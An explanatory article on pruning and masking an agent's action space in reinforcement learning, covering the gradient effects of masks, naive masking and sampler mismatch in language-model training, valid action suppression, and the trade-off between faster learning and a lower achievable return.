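# Pruning an agent's action space: when it speeds learning and when it hides missing ability

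## What it means to prune an action space

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its action space is the set of actions it can choose from. Pruning the action space means removing some of these actions, either permanently or only in situations where they are useless or dangerous.

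The main reason to prune an action space is its size. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) cites a nominal 1,837,080 actions for an agent playing the strategy game Dota 2. At any given moment, the game disallows most of them, such as buying an item without enough gold. An agent that never has to consider such moves tends to learn faster and score higher, but it may never learn that items cost gold. A pruned agent's success may therefore be partly due to whatever did the pruning.

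### A taxi with six actions

Gymnasium's *Taxi*, a small practice environment in a reinforcement learning library, is simple enough to follow by hand. A taxi drives around a five-by-five grid with a few internal walls and four stops marked Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. It must take a passenger from one stop to another. The six actions are driving south, north, east or west, picking up, and dropping off. The state combines 25 taxi positions, five places the passenger can be (a stop or the taxi itself) and four destinations, which makes 500 states. The reward is −1 for an ordinary step, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and 20 for a delivery, which ends the episode. The return is the total reward over an episode, so an agent that delivers on its thirteenth step gets 20 − 12 = 8.

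The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, which outputs a raw score, or logit, for every action. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$ in state $s$. Higher logits get higher probabilities, and no action ever gets exactly zero.

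Now suppose the taxi is at Red, in the top left corner of the map, and the passenger is waiting there. Walls block north and west, and there is nobody aboard to drop off. Gymnasium supplies an action mask of six ones and zeros with every state. Here the mask permits only south, east and pick up. A half-trained network might produce the logits below (the numbers are invented).

| Action | Logit | Probability without the mask | Permitted? | Probability with the mask |
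|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 0.52 | no | 0 |
| Pick up | 1 | 0.19 | yes | 0.58 |
| South | 0 | 0.07 | yes | 0.21 |
| East | 0 | 0.07 | yes | 0.21 |
| West | 0 | 0.07 | no | 0 |
| Drop off | 0 | 0.07 | no | 0 |

To apply the mask, the software replaces each forbidden logit with minus infinity, or a very large negative number, before the softmax. The forbidden actions then get zero probability, and the probabilities of the permitted actions increase so that they sum to one. Their ratios do not change, so picking up is 2.7 times as likely as driving south in both columns. The forbidden mass, $F$, is the total probability that the policy gave to forbidden actions before masking, here 0.67. Masking divides each permitted action's probability by $1 - F$.

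Left to itself, this network drives into the north wall more than half the time. Behind the mask, the same network looks like a fairly competent taxi driver. (The mask also changes the gradients from which the network learns, which matters a good deal for the speed of training.)

### Where the pruning happens

The crudest way to prune an action space is to remove an action from every state before training starts. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) surveyed how researchers and competition entrants set up video games for their agents, and found that nearly all had removed some actions. In Minecraft, people often remove "sneak" because it does little for progress, and "backward" because an agent still choosing actions at random would otherwise move back and forth in place instead of exploring.

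A mask is more selective because it removes an action only in some states. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* that a policy network has a fixed number of outputs. The agent therefore can't simply receive a different list of actions in each state. The network will produce a score for "drop off" even when the taxi is empty, and the implementation has to handle that score.

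Language models face the same kind of choice when they write. The state is the text so far, and the actions are the tokens of the vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. The model produces a logit for every token, and constrained decoding masks tokens at each step so that the finished output must fit a grammar or a template. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, writing code that has to name an existing block of memory. When the grammar required only a well-formed name, the mask allowed 32,451 possible first tokens, and the model named a block that did not exist. With a mask built from the names already declared in the program, it could name only existing blocks. Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantee concerns "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

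A game-playing agent usually trains with its mask in place, so the mask shapes what the agent learns, whereas a token mask is usually added after training, to a model that learned to write without it.

Deletions, masks and grammars are all examples of a constraint layer, meaning whatever sits between the policy and the world and removes actions.

### Penalties, no-ops and second attempts

Taxi uses two of the alternatives to pruning. With the mask off, an illegal pick-up brings a 10-point penalty, while driving into a wall has no effect beyond the usual one-point penalty for the step.

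A penalty leaves an action available, so the agent has to learn to avoid it. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess training, compares a mask with a fixed penalty that applies to every action outside the mask and ends the attempt. A finite penalty is a soft constraint. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy puts zero probability on those actions, as a hard mask does. But this equivalence holds only for the best policy, and an agent still in training has to take a penalized action to receive the penalty. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, 2018) adds that penalties are tricky to tune and may slow learning.

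Turning a bad action into a no-op (an action with no effect) makes the record of the agent's experience ambiguous. In a power-grid task in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (2025), an agent may try to disconnect a line that is already disconnected. If the software replaces this action with "do nothing", the record doesn't distinguish choosing to do nothing from attempting something impossible. The study used a mask instead.

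The remaining option is to reject an illegal action and have the policy choose again. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models that play games. A program checks each proposed move and, if it is illegal, prompts the model again with a warning. If the prompt stayed the same and each attempt were an independent draw, retrying until a move was legal would give exactly the same probabilities as a mask. It would take $1/(1-F)$ attempts on average, or about three for the taxi in the corner. Retrying is slower, but the number of rejections directly measures how often the policy gets the rules wrong. With a mask, that information is lost unless someone logs the forbidden mass.

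### What the removed actions would have taught

The literature does not define precisely which actions should be removed, and papers often group different kinds together. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, use "irrelevant" for actions that are physically impossible, forbidden by a specification, or plainly counterproductive. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) lists "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe" actions. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, count an action as valid only if it is both applicable and safe, so walking into lava and opening a door that is not there are both invalid. This grouping is harmless for most engineering purposes, but it is a problem for studying what an agent fails to learn, because an agent learns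 different things from each kind of action.

An invalid action has no effect or breaks the rules. By trying one, an agent learns what the action requires, such as a staircase for descending, or what blocks it, such as a wall north of Red. In Zork, a text adventure with more than a thousand possible commands, a player who types "climb the tree" in the wrong place learns that there are no trees to climb. Zahavy and colleagues, who worked with the game, call such commands irrelevant, but they are invalid by the definition used here.

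An irrelevant action works but does not help with the task. Irrelevance depends on the goal, so what an agent learns about such an action may no longer hold when the goal changes. In Minecraft, sneaking is irrelevant to gathering wood but could be essential to a task that involves creeping up on something. Taxi's mask marks only whether an action will change the state, so it does not rule out irrelevant actions. The taxi can still drive away from its passenger, or pick them up and set them down again in the same place.

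Destructive actions do serious or irreversible harm, and an agent that tries one learns what the harm is and what leads up to it. Taxi has none, since its worst outcome is the loss of 10 points. Where they exist, the harm may be too great to accept for the sake of learning, so designers add a shield, which blocks or replaces an unsafe action before it takes effect. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes swapping the unsafe action for a safe one, moving it to the nearest safe one, and masking it so that the agent cannot choose it. The first two happen after the agent has chosen, so it may still be possible to tell the agent that it chose badly.

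### Two ways to lose ability

Pruning can leave an agent unable to do something useful, either because the action is gone or because the agent never practised it. Without "west" in Taxi, an agent that starts outside the leftmost column can never reach Red or Yellow, however long it trains. Other losses are less severe. One of the button sets that Kanervisto and colleagues tested in the shooting game Doom let the agent turn left but not right, so it had to turn further to face some directions.

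The loss can also happen by accident, to a model that already has the skill. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a production system whose language model had tools for looking things up and also had to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The model stopped using its tools, even for tasks that required outside information, and returned tidy JSON without that information. Removing the format requirement, with the weights, prompts and tool definitions unchanged, brought the tool calls back. Li and colleagues traced the problem to the token mask. The serving software had compiled the JSON template into a grammar that did not allow the tags that open a tool call, so the model could not write them.

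The other loss is harder to see because the agent performs well while the constraint layer is in place and does badly only when it is removed. The dependence gap measures this loss as a trained agent's score with the layer minus the same agent's score without it.

Gymnasium's tutorial *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment* trains an agent using a table of values instead of a neural network. The table has one value for each of the 3,000 pairs of state and action. Every value starts at zero, and the agent mostly takes the permitted action with the highest value. The tutorial compares training with and without the mask but never removes the mask from an agent that trained with it. Its published code shows what would happen. The code skips the update on the step that ends an episode, so the 20 points for a delivery never enter the table, and every update that does occur pushes a value below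 zero. The agent never takes forbidden actions, so their values stay at zero. This is harmless while the mask is in place, but if it were removed, a forbidden action would have the highest value in any state where the agent had tried all the permitted ones. The agent would choose that action, the state would not change, and it would choose the same action again until the episode timed out at 200 steps.

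An agent trained without the mask has tried the forbidden actions, been penalized for them and lowered their values. The masked agent's table still holds the programmer's initial values for those actions, so it contains no information about walls. If those values had started at minus 100, the same agent would have driven well without the mask, still having learned nothing about walls. Neural networks are less clear-cut because what they learn in one state affects their outputs in others, but Zabounidis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the masked networks they trained, writing that the policy "appears to work only because the oracle intervenes", where the oracle is the source of the correct mask.

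### Whose score it is

A return measured behind a constraint layer therefore reflects the policy and the layer together. Lou and colleagues note that people often define an agent as this kind of combination, a language model plus the "harness" of code that connects it to the task. The policy's share of the decision can vary enormously. Stappert and colleagues use masks that keep an agent close to a human rule of thumb, so if the rule gives an order of 50 units, the mask might permit anything from 40 to 60. With a wide enough range the policy makes the whole choice, but if the range shrinks to the rule's own order, a random network behind the mask would score as well as a trained one.

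None of this is a problem if the layer is always there and always right. A chess program can check the rules at every move, so it would be odd to mark it down for not having memorised them. The same goes for a database assistant that can read the list of columns before it writes a query. Problems arise when the layer is missing, as when a robot moves from a simulator that could compute which actions were valid to a building where nothing can, or when the layer is wrong, as it was for Li and colleagues' JSON template. Even a layer that works correctly causes a problem when someone compares two models on a game and only one of them had its illegal moves filtered out.

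## How masking speeds learning

Masking actions during training changes what the network learns from each action, because the learning rule uses the probabilities that the mask has altered.

### The gradient with and without a mask

Most research on masking uses policy gradient methods. The agent takes an action, collects the rewards that follow, and adjusts its network to make actions with a high return more likely. The gradient gives the direction and relative size of each adjustment. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then collects a return $G$, the gradient for the logit $z_i$ is

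$$G\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial z_i} = G\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[i=a] - \pi(i \mid s)\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=a]$ is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. With a positive return, the chosen action's logit goes up, and every other logit goes down in proportion to its probability.

Huang and Ontañón illustrate the effect of a mask with an agent that takes one of four actions, after which the episode ends. The reward is always 1. All four logits are equal, so each action has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent takes $a_0$. The table compares the gradient when every action is valid with the gradient when $a_2$ is invalid and masked.

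| | $a_0$ (taken) | $a_1$ | $a_2$ (invalid) | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Most of the changes in the bottom row follow from the larger probabilities, but the zero comes from the mask, which replaced the network's score for $a_2$ with a constant. The score therefore had no effect on the probabilities, so its gradient is exactly zero, and the network learns nothing from this state about whether $a_2$ is good, bad or impossible.

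Huang and Ontañón prove that this is a legitimate way to train, even though something outside the network has interfered with the choice. They treat the mask as one more step in the network's own calculation. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities, $\pi'$, are a differentiable function of the network's parameters. The policy gradient theorem, the standard result that justifies these methods, requires only that. The masked gradient is therefore a correct policy gradient for $\pi'$, the policy that chose the action.

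It differs from the gradient for $\pi$, the same network without the mask. Training improves the combination of network and mask, and the objective does not reward the network for choosing sensible actions on its own.

### Harvesting on four maps

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game played on a grid. Their agents had the simple task of harvesting resources. A worker earns one point for collecting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. Each episode lasts at most 200 steps.

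Each order consists of eight choices, including which square's unit to command, what type of order to give it, and which square to attack. The choices of unit and target range over the whole map. Usually only two units, a base and a worker, can take orders, so a randomly chosen square has a 2 in 16 chance of containing one of them on a 4×4 map and a 2 in 576 chance on a 24×24 map. The mask covered only the unit and the target. An agent could still tell its worker to harvest an empty square, so it had to learn how to harvest.

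The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm designed to keep each update small. They trained for 500,000 steps, in four runs with different random seeds for each setting. Other agents trained without a mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. The table also includes "naive" masking, a faulty version explained below. An agent has solved a map when its average return over ten episodes reaches 40.

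| Map | Return with mask | Training needed to solve | Best return with a penalty | Return with naive mask | Training needed to solve, naive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 8.67% | 40 | 59.61 | 11.74% |
| 10×10 | 40 | 11.13% | 0.5 | 40 | 13.97% |
| 16×16 | 40 | 11.47% | 1 | 40 | 30.59% |
| 24×24 | 40 | 18.38% | 0.5 | 38.5 | 49.14% |

The masked agents reached 40 on every map. Huang and Ontañón write that the agents needed roughly 12% of training regardless of map size, but their table shows this figure doubling from the smallest map to the largest. That is still a modest increase, given that the largest map has 36 times as many squares.

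The penalised agents reached a return of 40 only on the 4×4 map with the 0.01-point penalty. On that map, penalties of 0 and 0.1 gave returns of about 30, and the 1-point penalty gave zero. Huang and Ontañón suggest that such a large penalty discourages exploration. On the larger maps, no penalty produced an average return above 1.

The masked agents had part of their advantage before they had learned much. They received their first reward after 250 to 400 steps (0.05% to 0.08% of training), or about two episodes. The network was still close to random by then, so this early reward was due to the mask. On the three larger maps, the penalised agents took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps to find their first reward.

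But they did find it with most of their training still to come, so a late start can't fully explain their failure. In eight of the nine combinations of a larger map and a nonzero penalty, the agents had almost entirely stopped selecting invalid units by the end of training. (With no penalty on the 24×24 map, about 198 of the 200 orders in an episode still went to an invalid square.) The agents in those eight combinations learned from the penalty which units they could command, but they hardly harvested anything.

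*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives a general reason why penalties are a poor way to teach an agent which actions are invalid. An action's validity is fixed, so the agent can learn it from one attempt. Rewards are often noisy, so the agent has to average them over many attempts. A penalty combines validity with the reward, so the agent learns validity as slowly as it learns the noisy reward.

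Reboul and colleagues analyse an agent that observes validity separately and without noise, so it never has to repeat a known mistake. If each attempt reveals an exact validity score, and that score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the state and action, the agent makes at most $d$ mistakes, however many states there are. They also prove that, given enough episodes, its worst-case loss is at least $(d-1)/4$ times the maximum reward for an episode. An agent with a ready-made mask avoids this loss.

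In some problems, nobody can easily supply the mask. In civil engineering, for example, checking whether one change to a design is permissible may require a long simulation. If the agent has to learn the mask itself, the reward it loses depends on where it makes its mistakes. Suppose an agent faces a row of doors. One leads to the full reward, many end the episode at once, and some lead to a corridor that pays slightly less than the full reward and ends at a copy of the same row of doors. An agent that treats every untried door as if it led to the full reward keeps trying new doors at the start, and each mistake loses it a whole episode. It would do better to walk down the corridor first and test the doors at the far end, where a mistake loses only the last point.

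### When the mask and the update do not match

Naive masking is an easy mistake to make. The software draws actions from the masked probabilities, so the game never receives a forbidden action, but the software calculates the gradient from the unmasked probabilities.

The problem with naive masking is hard to see from the returns. On the 4×4 map, the naively masked agents did better than the correctly masked ones because they learned to cross the map for extra resources. They did equally well on the next two maps and slightly worse on the largest, where they needed almost half of training to solve the task. The problem was clearer in the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update, which measures how far apart their action probabilities are. It was far higher than for any other method that Huang and Ontañón tested. The policy was changing too much at each update, which PPO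 is supposed to prevent.

The four-action example shows where some of this movement can come from. Every action earns the same reward, so there is nothing to learn and the average update should be zero. With correct masking, it is zero, because each permitted logit rises by 0.67 a third of the time and falls by 0.33 otherwise. With naive masking, each permitted logit rises by 0.75 a third of the time and falls by 0.25 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.08, while the logit of $a_2$ falls by 0.25 every time. If the reward were always −1, the signs would reverse and training would steadily raise the logit of the invalid action.

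In general, the permitted logits gain a total of $F$ times the return, where $F$ is the forbidden mass, and the forbidden logits lose the same amount. An untrained network on the 24×24 map spreads its choice of unit over 576 squares, so $F$ starts above 0.99. Most algorithms subtract an estimate of the average return before they update. A perfect estimate would cancel this drift, but the estimate is poor early in training.

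Existing software can prevent the mismatch. Stable-Baselines3 Contrib's Maskable PPO, an implementation of Huang and Ontañón's method, retrieves the mask automatically during training and uses it in learning. The user has to pass the mask in manually outside training.

The same problem arises when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, for example, a program checks them, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct ones. Many systems let the model choose only from its most likely tokens as it writes. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of them, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a given share. Both methods are masks, but they use the model's own probabilities to remove unlikely tokens instead of invalid ones. If the update then uses the full vocabulary,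 this is naive masking.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a remedy called "Keep Sampling Mask" in its report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). DeepSeek wanted to keep truncated sampling because it prevents extremely unlikely tokens from being drawn and then becoming training targets. Its software saves the mask for every token during sampling and applies the same mask to the policy during the update, so sampling and the update use the same set of actions. DeepSeek reports a qualitative benefit, that the method combined with top-p sampling "effectively preserves language consistency" during training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the formula, which masks the logits outside the saved set exactly as in a game. Its experiments avoid the problem more simply, by turning truncation off.

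Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, measured how the mismatch affects accuracy. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems, restricting each token to the 20 most likely and then to the top 95% of probability. The model began with 78.7% accuracy on held-out problems. After ten more updates without the mask, accuracy fell to 75.3%. When the updates also used the mask, it rose to 84.2%, almost the same as the 84.0% reached without truncation. The 8.8-point gain from masking the updates has a wide 95% interval, from 2.6 to 15.1, but it was positive in all four seeds. Some of it may be recovery from earlier damage, since the starting model had already been through 20 updates with the mismatch.

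This effect is large given that the excluded tokens held only about 1% of the probability on average in the experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model. The drift matters because it keeps going in the same direction. Each answer's score is its reward minus the average for its group, so the scores in a group add up to zero. But the update gives longer answers more weight because it counts tokens, and longer answers fail more often. The net push is therefore negative, which raises the probability of the excluded tokens, and the push gets stronger as that probability grows.

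When the smaller model trained this way, its entropy (how evenly it spreads its probability over tokens) rose sharply within 17 updates, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to zero by update 50. With the mask in the update, accuracy was 69.2% after 100 updates. Wang and colleagues could also reverse the drift by changing how they handled answers that ran out of space, a choice that seems unrelated to sampling. Counting those answers as failures drove entropy up, while leaving them out of the update drove it down. Without truncation, the two choices gave indistinguishable results.

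The usual correction for sampling from one distribution and training another is to weight each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. Here it left 98% of the effect in place. The ratio is the same number, $1-F$, for every token the truncated sampler can produce, so the correction only shrinks all the updates at that position by about 1% and can't make up for tokens the sampler never draws.

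Wang and colleagues surveyed training software and published recipes. They found 55 entries that specified the sampling method used during training, and seven of those had an uncorrected mismatch.

### Masking learned values

The taxi agent uses Q-learning, which learns values instead of probabilities. Each value in its table, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. *No Prior Mask* (2023) describes masking in Q-learning as taking the valid action with the highest value, so no probabilities need rescaling.

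Restricting the choice of action is not enough, however, because Q-learning also looks ahead to the next state when it updates an estimate. Gymnasium's tutorial therefore applies the mask in three places: to random exploratory actions, to the choice of the best action, and to the maximum inside the update,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \text{valid}(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Bigr]$$

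Here $s'$ is the next state and $r$ is the reward for the step. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the tutorial, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.95.

Leaving the mask out of that maximum would ruin the taxi's training. Every state in Taxi has at least one forbidden action, since the taxi can't pick up a passenger who is already aboard or drop off one who isn't. Forbidden actions stay at zero in the tutorial's table, and no value rises above zero, so an unmasked maximum would always be zero. The target for any ordinary step would then be −1 + 0.95 × 0 = −1, and driving towards the passenger would end up with the same value as driving away. With the mask, if the best permitted action in the next state has a value of −4, the target is −1 + 0.95 × (−4) = −4.8, so long and short routes can have different values.

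### How unmasked training suppresses actions it will need

Huang and Ontañón prove that masking is sound, but their proof doesn't explain why training without a mask can go so badly. In principle, a network could learn from experience that descending requires a staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues identify one obstacle to learning this, which they call valid action suppression.

An agent might have to walk down a long corridor to a staircase and then take the action "descend", which works only on the staircase. On the way, it sometimes tries to descend and wastes a step, and training lowers the logit for that action. A table could lower the logit separately for each square, but a network uses the same parameters everywhere, so the logit also falls at the staircase, where the agent has never been. By the time the agent gets there, it has almost stopped trying to descend.

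Their theorem requires two conditions. The first is that in every state the agent visits, the action is invalid and worse than the best valid alternative. The action needs no explicit penalty to be worse, since wasting a step is usually enough. The second is that the features of the unvisited state $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states. A state's features, $\phi(s)$, are the numbers in the network's last hidden layer that describe it. They overlap if the dot product of $\phi(s^*)$ with a weighted average of the visited states' features is positive. A visited state has more weight if the agent tries the action there often and loses more by doing so.

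The proof assumes that each logit is a dot product, $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, where $w_a$ holds the parameters for action $a$, and that the features stay fixed. Under the first condition, every update moves $w_a$ away from the weighted average of the visited features. Under the second, each update also lowers the logit at $s^*$ by some $\kappa > 0$. Let $K$ be the total reduction over all updates before the agent first reaches $s^*$.

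To turn the lower logit into a probability, the proof uses the fact that updates to a softmax policy only move score between actions. Across all $n$ actions, the changes in the logits at $s^*$ add up to zero. If the logits began equal, the average exponential of those changes can't be below 1, because the exponential function is convex. Their sum, which is the denominator of the softmax, is therefore at least $n$, and

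$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

With 43 actions and $K = 5$, for example, the probability is at most 0.00016, compared with 0.023 at the start.

Masking an action where it is impossible keeps the agent from learning to avoid it where it is needed, because the gradient for a forbidden logit is zero. Walking down a corridor where "descend" is masked doesn't adjust the agent's score for that action, so the agent can still choose it at the staircase. The zero gradient also means that the network doesn't learn where the action is impossible.

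Developers often add an entropy bonus to the objective, which rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. With an entropy coefficient $\beta$ and a maximum reward $r_{\max}$, Zabounidis and colleagues show that the bonus stops the suppression before the probability reaches zero, at a floor of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

A larger bonus raises the floor, but it also makes the agent act more randomly everywhere, which lowers sample efficiency (the agent needs more experience to learn). The floor also has little practical use. Their largest network trained with $\beta = 0.002$ and $\gamma = 0.999$. Even with a maximum reward of 1, this puts the floor at $e^{-500{,}000}$, and in practice an agent will never try an action with that probability.

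The second condition is easy to meet. In a network whose last hidden layer uses the common ReLU units, features are never negative, so the dot product is positive unless the staircase and the corridor activate entirely separate units. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between features in states where an action was valid and states where it was not. It was about 0.8 to 1.0 in masked networks. In unmasked networks it fell to about 0.3 for "descend", which they attribute to the policy's collapse rather than to the network learning what the action requires. A positive correlation suggests only that suppression will occur. It gives little indication of how close the probability comes to the bound, so their claim that the correlations confirm the bound is tight is too strong.

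### Craftax and MiniHack

The experiments used two games, Craftax and Craftax-Classic, in which progress depends on actions that are rarely valid. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors, where the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent can descend only from a ladder, and only after killing eight monsters on that floor. Typically, five to eight of the 43 actions are valid, and an invalid one does nothing and carries no penalty. Craftax-Classic is a smaller version with 17 actions and one floor.

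MiniHack is a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack. In the task used here, Corridor-5, the agent has 11 actions and must find its way through five rooms to a staircase, opening doors along the way. Reaching the staircase earns one point.

Zabounidis and colleagues trained one group of agents with the correct mask, one with no mask, and two with the mask plus a feasibility classifier. The classifier is extra outputs trained to predict, from the features the policy uses, which actions are valid. In one of these two groups, the training loss gave more weight to cases the classifier predicted poorly ("focal" loss). In the other, it also gave more weight to errors that would change the policy most ("KL-balanced" loss). All four groups used PPO with three kinds of network: a plain one, a recurrent one with some memory of earlier steps, and a larger hybrid. Training lasted a billion steps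 in Craftax and 200 million in MiniHack, with four seeds each.

Without a mask, the hybrid network's probability of descending where this was possible fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. In Corridor-5, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Early in training, the unmasked agents in Craftax chose a valid action less than 15% of the time, about the same as random choice.

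With the mask, the probability of each action stayed between about 0.5 and 1 where it was valid. Some of that difference comes directly from the mask: if it permits only five to eight actions, even an untrained network will descend with a probability of 0.13 to 0.2. The rest comes from learning, since the masked agent can discover early that descending leads to reward and reinforce it.

The suppression was temporary. The unmasked agent's probability of descending stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps, then recovered once the agent had reached enough ladders by chance to relearn the action's value. In another experiment, an agent with a classifier but no mask recovered after 125 to 150 million steps and matched the masked agents' return by 400 million.

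Zabounidis and colleagues also report that the hybrid agents needed 63% of their training to reach a return of 1.0 with the mask and 84% without it. They present this alongside their Craftax results, but their table lists it under Corridor-5, where 1.0 is the highest possible return. The standard deviations are 12 and 11 percentage points over four seeds, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The difference is clearer for the recurrent network, which needed 16% with the mask and 29% without it, with standard deviations of 2 points.

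By the end of training, the mask made much less difference. The returns below come from agents that still had their mask and agents that never had one.

| Environment | Network | Return without mask | Return with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax | Plain | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| Craftax | Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 |
| Craftax | Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 |
| Craftax-Classic | Plain | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| Craftax-Classic | Recurrent | 19.8 | 20.4 |
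| Craftax-Classic | Hybrid | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Corridor-5 | Plain | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Corridor-5 | Recurrent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Corridor-5 | Hybrid | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In Craftax, the mask raised the plain network's return by 13% and the other two networks' returns by about 4%. In Craftax-Classic, the masked hybrid finished slightly behind the unmasked one. Choosing a better network mattered far more than adding a mask, since the unmasked hybrid easily beat the masked plain network in Craftax.

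These differences are small compared with those in µRTS, where agents without a mask scored almost nothing on the larger maps. One reason is that the Craftax agents had 2,000 times as many training steps in which to recover. A random action in Craftax is also much more likely to be valid than a random choice of unit on a 24×24 map. A comparison that stops early will therefore credit a mask with a large gain in ability, even though some of that gain would disappear with more training.

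In Craftax, the hybrid network trained with both the mask and the KL-balanced classifier earned the highest return, 48.8, compared with 45.6 with the mask alone. Both agents had the correct mask at every step, so neither needed to predict which actions were valid. Learning to predict the mask still seems to have given the network better features for the rest of the game.

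## When pruning removes actions the best policy needs

The masks in µRTS and Craftax removed only actions that could not help. A mask that removes a useful action can also speed up learning, but it limits what the agent can ever achieve.

### The ceiling on return

An agent without a mask can follow any policy that a masked agent can, so masking cannot raise the best achievable return. It leaves that return unchanged if at least one optimal policy uses only permitted actions.

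Otherwise, the loss depends on how good the remaining actions are. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $V^*(s)$ be the return from the best action. Suppose that in every state the mask leaves at least one action whose $Q^*$ is within $\epsilon$ of $V^*$. An agent that always takes such an action loses at most $\epsilon$ at each step, with later losses discounted by $\gamma$:

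$$\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a small loss at each step can add up to a total loss 100 times as large. Removing "west" from Taxi is much worse, because no other action is a close substitute.

Removing actions the best policy needs lowers the highest score an agent can reach, but agents often fall well short of that score. A masked agent can still outscore an unmasked one if the mask helps it get closer to its own maximum.

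### What a smaller action set saves

Suppose an agent earns a reward only if it takes three particular actions in the right order, and it starts again after every third step. With 18 actions there are $18^3 = 5{,}832$ possible sequences, so an agent that chooses uniformly at random needs 5,832 tries on average. If pruning leaves six actions, it needs 216 tries, 27 times fewer. But if the rewarded sequence includes any of the 12 removed actions, the agent never finds it.

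The saving depends on knowing which actions to remove. If the sequence consists of three different actions and someone keeps six of the 18 at random, the chance of keeping all three is about 1 in 41.

How much pruning helps also depends on how much feedback the agent gets. If the agent learned after each action whether that action was correct, and could keep guessing until it got it right, it would need about 54 guesses with 18 actions and 18 guesses with six. Pruning would then reduce the number of guesses by a factor of three instead of 27.

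Standard regret bounds describe agents that learn from this kind of step-by-step information. Regret is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. For problems with a finite number of states, the best possible worst-case guarantee grows roughly as $\sqrt{AT}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of steps. Average regret per step then scales as $\sqrt{A/T}$, so an agent with three times as many actions needs three times as many steps to reach the same average.

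For a masked agent, "the best policy" in such a bound means the best one that obeys the mask. If that policy earns $\Delta$ less per step than the best policy overall, the two agents' losses are roughly

$$\text{all } A \text{ actions: } c\sqrt{AT} \qquad\qquad \text{only } A' \text{ actions: } c\sqrt{A'T} + \Delta T$$

where $c$ stands for everything else that makes the problem hard. The pruned agent does better at first, because it has less to learn. It falls behind after

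$$T = \frac{c^2\bigl(\sqrt{A}-\sqrt{A'}\bigr)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

steps. Halving $\Delta$ makes its lead last four times as long, and if the mask removes nothing useful, $\Delta$ is zero and the lead is permanent. Since these are worst-case formulas, they give the general shape of the trade-off and can't predict when a particular agent will fall behind.

Zahavy and colleagues estimate how many samples an agent can need to learn that a single action is invalid. They use a known lower bound for each pair of state and action, $\epsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-3}\log(1/\delta)$, where $\epsilon$ is the gap in value between the action and the best one, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. An action that does nothing only delays the agent by a step, so the gap is $(1-\gamma)V^*(s)$. Substituting this gives a number of samples proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$, a factor of 10 billion for $\gamma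 = 0.99$. Most agents would need far fewer samples, since the bound comes from problems that are hard by design, and an agent can often see that nothing happened.

### Planning with affordances

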